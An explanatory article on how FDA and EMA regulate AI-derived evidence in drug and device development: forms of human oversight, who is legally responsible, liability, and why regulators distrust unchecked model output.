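# Human oversight of AI in drug development and medical devices: what regulators require and why they hesitate over unsupervised evidence

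## What is AI-derived evidence, and what can a human in the loop do?

Before a company can sell a new medicine, or many kinds of medical device, it has to show that the product is safe, works and can be made to a consistent standard. The proof consists of laboratory results, animal studies, clinical trials and manufacturing records, and companies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to produce or analyse parts of it. AI-derived evidence means AI-generated data or analysis that a company offers in support of a product's safety, effectiveness or quality.

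Someone with the right training normally checks AI-derived evidence before anyone relies on it. For example, a pathologist checks tissue readings, a toxicologist checks predictions of harm, and a process engineer checks factory data. Unsupervised evidence is AI-derived evidence that no qualified person has checked. The term is unrelated to unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. Evidence from a model trained on slides that experts labelled is still unsupervised if no qualified person checks it, while experts may closely review the output of a model trained without labels.

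An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices in the United States, has done so in new documents since 16 November. FDA (2026) explained that its older documents stand as written, that companies face no new requirement, and that SI has the same legal definition AI had. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so an FDA page about SI may describe a simple program that counts cells. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The legal definition may still change, because the order gave the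 President's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory one (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*).

### How a drug or a device reaches the market

In the United States, the company behind a drug, called the sponsor, starts with laboratory and animal tests. FDA then has 30 days to review the plans for the first trial in people before it begins. According to FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*, the agency can delay an early trial or stop one already running. When the trials are done, the sponsor files a new drug application. FDA's *New Drug Application (NDA)* lists what reviewers must decide: whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use and its benefits outweigh its risks, whether the labelling is right, and whether the manufacturing methods and controls preserve the drug's identity, strength,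 quality and purity. Outside advisory committees may give an opinion, but FDA makes the final decision.

In the European Union, national authorities give permission for trials. For most new, innovative medicines, the company then sends a single application to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), where a committee of experts from the member states assesses it and makes a recommendation. The European Commission, not EMA, decides whether to allow the medicine onto the market, within 67 days of receiving the recommendation, as EMA's *Authorisation of medicines* describes. Most generic medicines go through national authorities instead.

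Most of the evidence in a European application comes from studies the developer paid for, as EMA acknowledges. Assessors can question the company, ask for further analyses and request inspections, but they see the data late. If a model misread data during a trial, the people best placed to notice worked for the sponsor or its contractors, perhaps years earlier.

Devices follow a different path in Europe. The manufacturer alone is responsible for a device and defines its intended purpose, according to *Medical devices*, a page from the Austrian regulator BASG. The EU sorts devices into four classes based on that purpose and their inherent risks, according to a Commission proposal to revise the rules, published by the Council of the EU. Above the lowest class, the manufacturer has to bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that audits its quality system and, depending on the device,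 reviews its technical files and clinical evaluation. EUPATI's *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment* lists these classes as IIa, IIb and III, and B, C and D for laboratory diagnostics. The manufacturer then affixes the CE mark, its own declaration that the device meets the requirements. In the United States, FDA itself reviews novel devices before they go on sale.

### Where AI enters

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* reports that the agency's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, from every phase the centre regulates.

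Discovery, the search for a molecule worth testing, concerns regulators least because the developer bears the loss if a model picks poor candidates. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a nonbinding draft guidance for drug makers, does not cover discovery. EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) takes a similar position, but adds that once discovery results become part of the evidence for regulatory review, the company should follow the principles for laboratory and animal work and review its models and datasets for bias.

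In laboratory and animal studies, companies use models to predict how a drug moves through the body and what it does there, and sometimes to reduce the number of animal experiments. The risk is greater when a prediction shapes the first trial in humans. For such models, EMA may expect tests on newly collected data and an analysis plan fixed in advance.

AI has more uses in clinical trials. A model can extract outcomes from health records or wearable sensors, or sort patients by risk. FDA illustrates the second use with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants a model to predict who is at low risk, using baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send those people home based on that prediction alone. EMA treats any model that transforms, analyses or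 interprets trial data as part of the statistical analysis. In a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind on which approval usually rests, the sponsor has to freeze and document its models before anyone unblinds the data and learns which patients received the drug.

FDA's manufacturing example is Drug B, an injectable medicine in multidose vials. A camera system with an AI model inspects the fill level of every vial, and staff also measure the volume in a representative sample from each batch, so batch release never depends on the model alone. EMA expects AI use to grow in process design, quality control during production and batch release.

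After a medicine is approved, companies must keep collecting and reporting suspected side effects. AI can sort these reports, grade their severity and search them for warning signs. EMA allows more flexibility here than at any other clinical stage. It accepts models that keep learning from new reports, but doesn't allow models to keep learning during pivotal trials.

Companies also use AI to write documents. FDA's draft guidance does not cover using AI to write submissions or do other internal work, if this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. EMA wants close human supervision wherever AI drafts or translates product information, because language models tend to produce plausible but wrong text.

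### AI as a tool and AI as the product

Patients never deal directly with most of the systems described so far. But when a hospital buys a program to read scans, the AI is the product, and device law applies to it. Regulators distinguish the two kinds of software by the purpose for which they are offered or used, and have a term for each.

A device's intended use is the purpose for which its maker offers it, and the maker has to test the device against that purpose. For a model that helps to develop a drug, the equivalent term is context of use, which FDA defines as the model's specific role and scope in addressing a question. The role of Drug A's model is to divide participants into low and high risk, and its scope is that its output alone determines who goes home. The role of Drug B's model is to detect wrong fill volumes, and its scope is narrower because staff also measure a sample. The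 draft recommends that sponsors state whether other information, such as animal or clinical studies, will also be used to answer the same question.

The same program can produce evidence about a drug and also be a medical device. For example, a trial of a drug against liver scarring might take a biopsy from each of 500 patients before and after treatment, producing a thousand tissue slides. A pathologist would ordinarily grade each slide from 0 (no scarring) to 4 (cirrhosis), but the sponsor could have a model do the grading and use the change in grade to determine whether the drug worked. The model's output would then be AI-derived evidence about a drug, and the regulator would judge it for that context of use. If the company later sold the same model to hospitals for diagnosing patients, the model would have an intended use and probably count as a device.

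A sponsor may also use a device that already carries the CE mark to measure results in a trial, and EMA warns that the device may have to meet further requirements for that purpose. Where a medicine's official product information refers to an AI tool for choosing the dose, EMA assesses the safety and efficacy of the medicine together with the tool. EMA does not decide whether software is a device. FDA's draft notes that a model may be a device, depending on its intended use, but leaves the test for that to other documents.

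### Forms of oversight

The liver trial can have a lot of human oversight or very little, and people in the field loosely call most of it "human in the loop". Strictly, the term means that a qualified person reviews each output before it takes effect. A pathologist opens all thousand slides and confirms or changes the model's grade for each one before it enters the trial database. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) define the term this way for hospitals in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, and their definitions also fit trials fairly well. *Regulatory Perspectives for AI/ML Implementation in Pharmaceutical GMP Environments* (2025) makes the same distinction for medicine factories. GMP stands for good manufacturing practice, the binding quality rules.

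With a human on the loop, the grades go straight into the database while a pathologist monitors the system and can step in. The sponsor sets rules in advance for which cases a person must see, such as blurred slides or very small samples. Poursoltan and colleagues note that some models can return "I don't know" when their training data represent a case poorly. The pathologist might also notice that the grades from one hospital have suddenly risen.

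In a drug trial, this power to step in is limited once the sponsor has unblinded the data. After that, EMA regards any change to a model or to data processing that was not in the plan as making the analysis post hoc, and so unsuitable as confirmatory evidence. A pathologist who finds a fault before unblinding can have it corrected, but finding it afterwards may mean that the sponsor can no longer use its main result as confirmatory evidence.

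Sampling after the fact takes even less of the reviewer's time. Poursoltan and colleagues count it as a kind of human-on-the-loop oversight, though it does a different job from live monitoring. Suppose the model has misgraded 20 of the thousand slides and the pathologist regrades 50 at random. There is about a 35 per cent chance that the sample will contain none of the 20. Sampling lets the sponsor estimate how often the model goes wrong, but it leaves most of the individual mistakes uncorrected. It can still matter a lot to a regulator. The batch sample for Drug B is a check of this kind, and it lowers the risk that FDA would assign to the model.

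A human can also sign off on the results. The senior physician or statistician who signs the trial report answers for it, very likely without having looked at a single slide. The signature catches no errors by itself, but it settles who is responsible, and regulators insist on that whatever the technology. EMA holds the sponsor responsible for ensuring that every algorithm, model and dataset is fit for purpose, and in American drug factories the quality control unit is ultimately responsible for the finished product. In April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had relied on AI-written specifications and procedures. According to Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026), the firm's representatives allegedly said they had not known about a requirement because the AI had not flagged it.

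Poursoltan and colleagues describe two further arrangements. In silent deployment, the model runs in the background and nobody acts on its output. The liver sponsor could do this in an earlier trial to compare the model's grades with the pathologists' before relying on the model. In automated use, the system does the whole task and escalates only the cases that meet fixed criteria. Poursoltan and colleagues think human review of each output may remain the right long-term choice for many uses.

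Usage varies outside medicine. *Let Me Take Over*, a paper on human control of AI, notes that the EU's expert group on AI ethics also used the term "human in command". *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM*, on personnel management, explains this term as the power to decide whether, when and how to use a system. It also applies "on the loop" to people who intervene while developers are still building the system. When a company says it keeps a human in the loop, it is therefore worth finding out what that person looks at and when.

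### Three places to check

A qualified person can examine a model's input data, its outputs, or the design of the system. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), written jointly with FDA, address all three. They call for traceable records of data sources and processing, sound model design, and performance tests of the complete system, including how people and the AI work together. They also call for expertise in both the technology and its context of use throughout the system's life.

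In the liver trial, a person checking the data first asks whether the laboratories stained and scanned the slides properly and whether each sample is large enough to grade. They also ask whether competent pathologists labelled the slides the developer used to train the model, and whether those slides came from patients like those in the trial. According to *Clinical AI in Radiology* (2026), radiologists already do similar work. They label images and test outputs during development, and later edit what the AI produces for the patient's record.

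Checking the outputs means reviewing all of the model's grades or a sample of them. This is the most direct way to find a slide that the model graded wrongly, but a poor way to discover that the grading scale misses the change that matters to patients, because every grade can be correct according to the scale.

That kind of fault is a matter for the design stage, when the pathologist helps to decide what question the model should answer, what counts as a correct grade, how large an error the trial can tolerate and which slides must go to a person. The pathologist also helps to plan a test on slides that weren't used to develop the model. This takes about as much work for a thousand slides as for a hundred thousand, whereas the work of reading every output grows with the number of slides. But a test shows only how the model performs under similar conditions. If a hospital replaces its scanner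 halfway through the trial, the model may receive images unlike the ones it was trained on, a problem known as data drift. Its grades may then get worse, and the original test report won't show it.

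## Would a regulator accept a drug or device developed without human oversight?

Regulators in the United States and the EU do not ask who or what thought of a molecule, so a company can let an AI model choose one with no chemist involved and still apply to sell the drug. But the law requires a person or company to run the trials, release each batch and answer for the application, and regulators check who fills each role. An application for a drug or device with nobody in those roles would fail. Most AI-derived evidence falls between these cases. No general rule requires a person to check every output, and how much checking regulators expect depends on the possible consequences of an error.

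### A molecule that AI found

A molecule proposed by an AI model has to go through the same laboratory, animal and human tests as one proposed by a chemist. Those tests should expose a poor choice, which is presumably why FDA's 2025 draft guidance does not cover drug discovery.

The exclusion ends when a sponsor starts to rely on the model's output as evidence. If a company uses a toxicity model to choose among 50 molecules and later cites the same model's prediction to justify skipping an animal study, the draft applies to that prediction. FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure whether the draft covers their use of AI to ask early.

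Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to discover rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. Patients live for three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose team led the trial in patients. Insilico's AI picked out a protein called TNIK as a target and then generated a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to naming a drug candidate. Researchers tested the molecule in animals and then in a placebo-controlled trial with 78 healthy volunteers.

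Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported the next step, a small randomised trial in 71 patients in China. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the trial was designed to assess safety and tolerability. Patients took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks, and stayed on their usual medicines. The rare adverse events included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

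The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6), according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. Each group had about 18 patients, and the two intervals overlap. The difference between the groups is about 119 ml, and a rough calculation from the intervals gives a plausible range from just below zero to nearly 250 ml. The quality-of-life data were mostly inconclusive, and the investigators called for longer trials in more varied patients.

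Insilico Medicine has started a 52-week, double-blind, placebo-controlled phase 3 trial of rentosertib in 320 patients (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). It will run at 47 centres in China and mainly measure how fast patients lose lung capacity over a year, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September. Zuojun Xu, the physician leading the trial, expects final approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if things go well.

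The company also uses an AI model to predict the results of its trials. That may help it decide where to spend money, but it still has to run the trials. Rentosertib's origin has not excused it from any of the usual steps. However, physicians led its trials in patients, so the drug is a poor test of whether regulators would accept unsupervised evidence.

### Who has to answer for the work

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company must show that its drug works through adequate and well-controlled investigations "by experts qualified by scientific training and experience". The results must also be strong enough for such experts to conclude, fairly and responsibly, that the drug has the effect the company claims. A trial that software designed, ran and interpreted with no expert involved would not meet these requirements, however strong its results.

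FDA's trial regulations assign duties to particular parties. The sponsor must choose investigators with suitable training and experience. Each investigator signs a commitment to conduct or supervise the work personally, and FDA can disqualify one who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules. A sponsor may transfer duties to a contractor, but only in writing, and it keeps any duty not listed. The contractor must be a "person", which in this law includes individuals, partnerships, corporations and associations. An AI model is none of these, so a sponsor that gives a model a task keeps the related duty.

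The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation similarly requires every trial to have a sponsor and every investigator to be a doctor or a member of another profession that national law accepts for the role. For animal safety studies, FDA requires a study director, who must be a scientist or other trained professional and has overall responsibility for conducting, interpreting and reporting the study.

In American drug factories, the quality control unit must review and approve the production records before a batch goes out. In the EU, an individual must certify that each batch complies with the law and with the medicine's marketing authorisation. Each manufacturer must have at least one such "qualified person", who normally has a degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or a related science and two years of practical experience.

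Device makers in the EU must run a quality management system and have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, who makes sure the company checks its devices before releasing them. Since February 2026, the US FDA's device rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international quality standard that requires makers to record who authorised each product's release.

If a model had released 10,000 batches of a drug without a mistake and the factory's owner closed the quality unit as unnecessary, the next batch would be "adulterated" under American law, even if nothing was wrong with it. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies that word to any drug whose manufacture does not follow good manufacturing practice (GMP). In the EU, the company could not sell the batch without the qualified person's certificate. The model's record would not be a defence in either place.

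These rules predate the use of AI in drug factories but still make sense. A model's record covers only the conditions it has already been used in. If a supplier changes an ingredient, or a trial participant falls ill in an unexpected way, someone has to decide whether to stop and then explain the decision to an inspector. The law also relies on the threat of punishment, which has no effect on software. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a company warehouse. It held that managers can be guilty if they had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so, even if they took no direct part in it.

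However, a responsible person does not have to read everything. EU manufacturing rules allow the qualified person to rely on the quality system and on colleagues' checks. In the liver trial, the sponsor could satisfy every rule on who is responsible and still put a thousand unchecked grades into the database, and the regulator would have to decide whether to believe them. Having people in the right posts is not always enough in a factory either. In April 2026, for example, FDA warned a manufacturer over AI-written procedures.

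### How much oversight EMA and FDA ask for

EMA's 2024 reflection paper sets out principles and is not legally binding. It calls for closer scrutiny of two kinds of AI use. A use has "high patient risk" if an error could affect someone's safety, and "high regulatory impact" if it could substantially affect a regulator's decision, as when a model measures the main outcome of a late-stage trial. For a clinical trial use of either kind, EMA may ask for the full model architecture, development logs and training data, unless it has already qualified the method, meaning formally assessed it for that use. If the model comes from an outside supplier, EMA expects the supplier to have gone through qualification.

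EMA prefers models whose reasoning people can trace. It may accept an opaque model if the developer shows that transparent ones don't perform well enough. In that case, it wants detailed test results and a plan for monitoring the model.

EMA does not generally require human review of each AI output. Its clearest demand for supervision concerns product information that AI drafts or translates. It wants a risk management plan for every model, "especially those where there is no human-in-the-loop". The plan should list the ways the algorithm is likely to fail, the consequences of a wrong prediction, and how to suspend the model or take it out of service. EMA also suggests that staff regularly classify a sample of the data by hand to detect any decline in performance.

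A company that proposes to use a model without case-by-case review is not breaking any principle in the paper. That does not mean a sponsor can leave a pivotal trial to a model, because EMA still expects tests on newly collected data when a model affects the main outcome.

EMA has not replaced the paper, and the paper's web page, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle*, presents it as current thinking. New guidance on AI in clinical development is still being scoped and drafted, according to notes that EMA (2026) published after a June meeting with industry. Regulators plan to consult the public on a concept paper first and to finish the guidance in 2027. They also plan separate question-and-answer guidance on AI in monitoring the safety of medicines already on the market. In early results of a survey on what that guidance should cover, reported in EMA's *Final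 Minutes* (2026), respondents from industry and the regulators considered human oversight the most critical topic.

The European Commission has also proposed a Biotech Act that would require EMA to develop guidance on AI throughout a medicine's lifecycle. Parliament and Council were still negotiating the act in June 2026.

EMA and FDA published their ten joint principles on 14 January 2026. They are voluntary for now, according to Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026), though the law firm expects them to shape later guidance. Principle 2 bears most directly on human checking. It calls for "proportionate validation, risk mitigation, and oversight based on the context of use" and on the model's risk. If the risks differ enough, a sponsor could meet it by having a pathologist read every slide in one trial and a periodic sample in another.

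EMA explains the first principle, "human-centric by design", only as alignment with ethical and human-centric values, and does not mention reviewing outputs. None of the ten principles requires a human in the loop, sets a number of outputs for people to check, or states when a model is safe enough to run without review.

In its 2025 draft guidance, FDA also proposes that oversight by the agency and the sponsor should match the model's risk. The agency has not finalised the draft, and even a final version would contain only recommendations, so companies could take other approaches.

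### Signs of openness, and their limits

In April 2026 FDA asked for comments on a proposed pilot programme for AI in early-phase trials. *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026) lists dose escalation, safety monitoring and the decision to move from phase 1 to phase 2 among the possible uses. EMA classes AI that assigns treatments or sets doses as high-risk for patients even in early trials, so the pilot could include uses that EMA considers high-risk.

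However, the notice does not relax any sponsor's duties, and FDA intends to apply the considerations in its 2025 draft. FDA still has to work out how such a programme would run. In the notice, it also asks how to measure agreement between AI-supported and traditional decisions, and what role investigators and patient groups should play in governing the AI.

FDA planned to announce selection criteria for the pilot in July and choose participants in August, according to TechTarget's *FDA moves toward real-time review of clinical trial data*. But FDA (2026) then extended the comment period, which ran to 29 June. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reported that companies and academics asked the agency to explain the pilot's objectives and set up a governance structure with specific metrics.

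FDA is also testing whether it can see trial data as they arrive. AstraZeneca and Amgen are each running a cancer trial that sends safety signals and results to the agency in real time, and FDA has received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial. Real-time access would give regulators more oversight of a trial and perhaps let them notice a model's errors earlier.

Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that by late July 2026 the commissioner, Marty Makary, had stepped down, and the chief AI officer and acting chief information officer had left. Kyle Diamantas, then acting commissioner, said AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft lists as the drug centre's contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was leading and governing the agency's AI work. Much of that work concerns FDA's own use of AI, such as Elsa, a language model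 that helps staff write and summarise reports. Sponsors, meanwhile, cannot be sure when the draft will become final or whether it will change first.

European regulators met industry on 5 October 2026 to discuss, among other things, the planned guidance for clinical development. ICT&health's *Europe seeks common ground on AI in drug regulation* describes the group as a forum that adds no binding requirements. It also does not assess individual medicines, so no company could have received a decision on its own model there. The British regulator, the MHRA, is at an earlier stage. In September it asked companies and researchers how they use AI to predict and assess the safety of medicines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

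### Who is liable when an AI error harms a patient?

An AI system cannot be liable under American or EU law, so an injured patient has to claim against a company, a doctor or a hospital. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive, which changes the rules for companies, into national law. It will cover products that go on the market after that date, while the 1985 directive will continue to govern older ones.

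Under both directives, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The revised directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program can therefore claim against its developer without proving negligence. If the program is part of a larger device, the device maker may also be liable.

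Patients will also find it easier to prove a case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product defective if the company does not. It must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

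A company can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. The company's own knowledge does not matter, so a company that never asked an expert to review its model's output cannot defend itself by saying it did not know about the error.

The directive applies less directly when AI produced the evidence but is not part of what the patient receives. Suppose a model misses signs of liver damage in trial slides and the drug goes on sale without a warning. The defective product is the drug, so the patient claims against its maker. Whether the maker can recover the money from the model's supplier will depend largely on their contract. The reflection paper also refers to a planned EU directive on AI liability that would have made some fault-based claims easier, but the Commission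 withdrew the proposal in 2025.

In the United States, patients sue mainly under state law, and FDA approval does not always protect the company. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed a patient's claim that a drug's warnings were inadequate, although FDA had approved the label. For devices that have passed premarket approval, FDA's strictest review, *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) blocks most claims that would impose safety requirements different from FDA's. Courts disagree on whether software counts as a product.

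Drug makers can often argue that they only had to warn the prescribing doctor, whose job is to advise the patient. This defence assumes that a doctor stands between the company and the patient, so a company whose software chose a treatment on its own would probably have trouble using it.

Trial participants have separate protections if they are injured. In FDA's Drug A example, a participant might be sent home because of the model's error and have the life-threatening reaction there. EU countries must have a system to compensate people for injuries in clinical trials. US federal rules do not require sponsors to compensate injured participants, but if a trial involves more than minimal risk, the consent form must explain whether compensation is available. The form may not ask participants to give up their legal rights, so the injured person could still sue the sponsor or the investigator for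 relying on the model.

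## Why do regulators hesitate over evidence that no qualified person has checked?

The law determines who is responsible for a drug or device, but regulators must also decide whether to believe the results. FDA's 2025 draft guidance lists four things that make AI-derived evidence hard to judge: unrepresentative data, opaque methods, uncertain accuracy and data drift. Inspectors expect to trace any result to its source and repeat it, which can be difficult with AI. If many companies rely on the same faulty model, the same mistake can appear in all their applications.

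### Unrepresentative data

A model learns most about the cases that are common in its training data. Suppose the developer trained the liver model mainly on slides from people with viral hepatitis, and the trial enrols people with fatty liver disease, in which scarring usually starts in a different part of the tissue. The model might miss early scarring in many participants and still return a grade for every slide. *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says this kind of skew often doesn't show in the output. If the model made the mistake equally often in the drug and placebo groups, the error would be more likely to hide a real benefit than to produce a false one.

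A pathologist who has mostly seen hepatitis could make the same mistake. A developer can at least count what is in a training set and test the model separately on each group of patients, which nobody can do with a pathologist's memory. But someone has to know that the cause of the scarring matters before they think to check for it.

### Opaque methods

Another statistician can repeat each step of a conventional test, but a neural network that grades a slide passes it through a very large number of learned values, with no intermediate steps that a person can read. A reviewer may therefore be unable to tell whether the model responded to scar tissue or to a quirk of one hospital's scanner. A bankruptcy court faced the same problem in *In re Celsius Network*, where it excluded an expert's valuation report because the expert could not adequately explain or validate the AI-assisted analysis, according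 to Crowell & Moring.

However, a method that people can follow may still give the wrong answer. *BIABench* (2026) gave microscope images to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. In one run, the agent reported counting 1,609 cell nuclei in 27 sets of images, and it had produced a quality-control picture for each set. The benchmark's judge rated the procedure as sound, but the result scored at or near zero. Reading through the agent's work would not have revealed the error, but comparing its files with the correct answer did.

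Regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show that the drugs work. By the same reasoning, they could accept an opaque model that does well in a good test. But such a test needs correct answers to compare against, and in medicine these usually come from qualified people.

### Uncertain accuracy

A test measures a model's average accuracy. If the liver model graded 95% of test slides correctly, the sponsor could expect about 50 wrong grades among the thousand in the trial, but would not know which ones they were.

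AI systems often give no warning when they fail. *Fail Loudly* (2026) tested two data-analysis systems on 1,054 tasks. One, built to check its own work repeatedly, gave a plausible but wrong answer with no sign of trouble in 405 tasks. The paper's own system, which added checks while the analysis was running, did the same in 289, more than a quarter.

Comparing several automatic checkers can show where errors are likely to be. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automatic checker accepted 14,274 claims about European heart guidelines. Experts reviewed 100 of them and found five wrong, giving an estimated overall error rate of 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.7). Of the reviewed claims that a second automatic judge had disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of those chosen at random. A sponsor could therefore send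 disputed claims to a person. None of the five errors was an outright invention, but one turned a weaker treatment recommendation into the strongest kind.

### Data drift

Data drift can be harder to spot than a new scanner in the liver trial. In the trial of FDA's hypothetical Drug A, a model uses laboratory values to decide who can go home. Suppose the trial switches to a laboratory whose test gives readings 10% lower for the same blood. If high readings are a sign of danger, the model will classify some high-risk participants as low-risk and send them home. Each reading will look plausible, and the model will be working as it did when it passed its test.

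Rahul Gupta, president of the biotechnology company GATC Health, suggests freezing models for regulatory use and treating their output as supportive rather than decisive evidence (BioSpace's *3 Top Challenges Facing Regulatory Professionals Right Now*). But the laboratory can still change after the model is frozen. Rerunning old data through the model would not reveal a difference between laboratories, because neither the data nor the model would have changed. The sponsor would need to send identical blood samples to both laboratories and compare the readings, which is an ordinary precaution in laboratory work.

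Companies that make devices using generative AI, which produces text or images, often build on another company's model. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that FDA's device centre, in an August 2026 discussion paper, raised the concern that device makers have limited insight into these underlying models. The supplier might change the model without the device maker knowing what is different.

### Tracing and repeating a result

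FDA inspectors check a trial by comparing figures in the application with source records such as hospital charts. They need to be able to trace a percentage in a table back to the patients it was calculated from.

*Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that made a table of side effects for a trial. The agent's first version identified the patients who had each side effect, but not the full group from which it had calculated the percentages, so nobody could fully recalculate them. After criticism from an automatic reviewer, the agent stated in advance which patients it would count and listed all of them. The numbers in the table did not change, but its score rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Software can keep a more complete record than most people would, so traceability is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. The record does not show whether the agent chose the right group of patients,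 so a biostatistician has to judge that.

A language model's results can be hard to repeat because the model usually chooses each word partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Steven Musser, a senior FDA official, raised this problem at a conference in May 2026, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. If an FDA reviewer reran an analysis and got different grades for 30 patients, it would be unclear which set to believe. The problem mostly concerns language models, because many image models always return the same grade for the same file.

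One solution is to keep language models away from the calculations. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an agent for bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. The language model chooses the next command from written decision tables, and conventional software computes every number. Each permitted path ends in either the software's decision or a referral to a person. This works well for bioequivalence because statisticians have agreed on a standard calculation, whereas no such calculation exists for reading a tissue slide.

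### Shared error

Different pathologists make different mistakes, and in a large trial many of these cancel out. But a model's mistakes may recur in every trial that uses it.

Using several AI models to check each other may not catch their errors. Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026), in *From API to Action*, had language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta extract details from the registry records of 67 trials of electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Average accuracy ranged from 93.7% to 98.9%, depending on the item. But one trial included electrodes that surgeons implant in the brain, and all four models classified it as non-invasive, even though each quoted the sentence that named the implants. If four independent checkers each missed 5% of errors, all four would miss the same error only about six times in a million. Language models learn from much of the same text,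 so their errors are not independent. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but their agreement would still not prove them right.

The problem could also affect both sides of an application, because FDA uses AI in its own reviews. It launched Elsa, an AI assistant for staff, in June 2025, and more than 70% of them had used it six months later, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA says agentic AI is used for premarket reviews*. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that some found it accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that early versions invented studies and that FDA later moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. Version 4.0, released in May 2026, can search data from more than 40 previously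 separate FDA systems. Athni warns that one retrieval or summarising error could now spread through a whole review.

According to Mintz, FDA's plans for real-time trials would have sponsors use AI to interpret trial data as they arrive, and FDA would then use its own AI to interpret what the sponsors report. If both sides used the same model, or similar ones, a sponsor's mistake might look correct to the agency. Musser also pointed out that an AI tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without accounting for which studies were better.

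Human experts share errors too, since they learn from the same textbooks, and a developer who finds a fault in a model can correct it everywhere at once. Combining different kinds of checks also catches more errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test in which 416 errors were planted in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. A program with fixed rules caught 71% of them, a majority vote of AI judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The majority vote caught all the wrong medical codes, which the rules had missed entirely. According to Skadden, FDA has also built a system called REN Bench to test the output of language models against the agency's own data.

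### Why a computer can check a proof but not a scan

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the Lean community certified it the next day. People still had to check that the statement in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, but they did not have to trust Claude or read the whole proof.

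Clinical evidence has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A computer cannot establish by logic alone whether a patient's tumour has grown. It can check that the measurement is in millimetres, that the patient was in the trial and that the percentages in a table are right. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a system that does some of these checks on trial reports, using language models to interpret the tables and conventional software to check the arithmetic.

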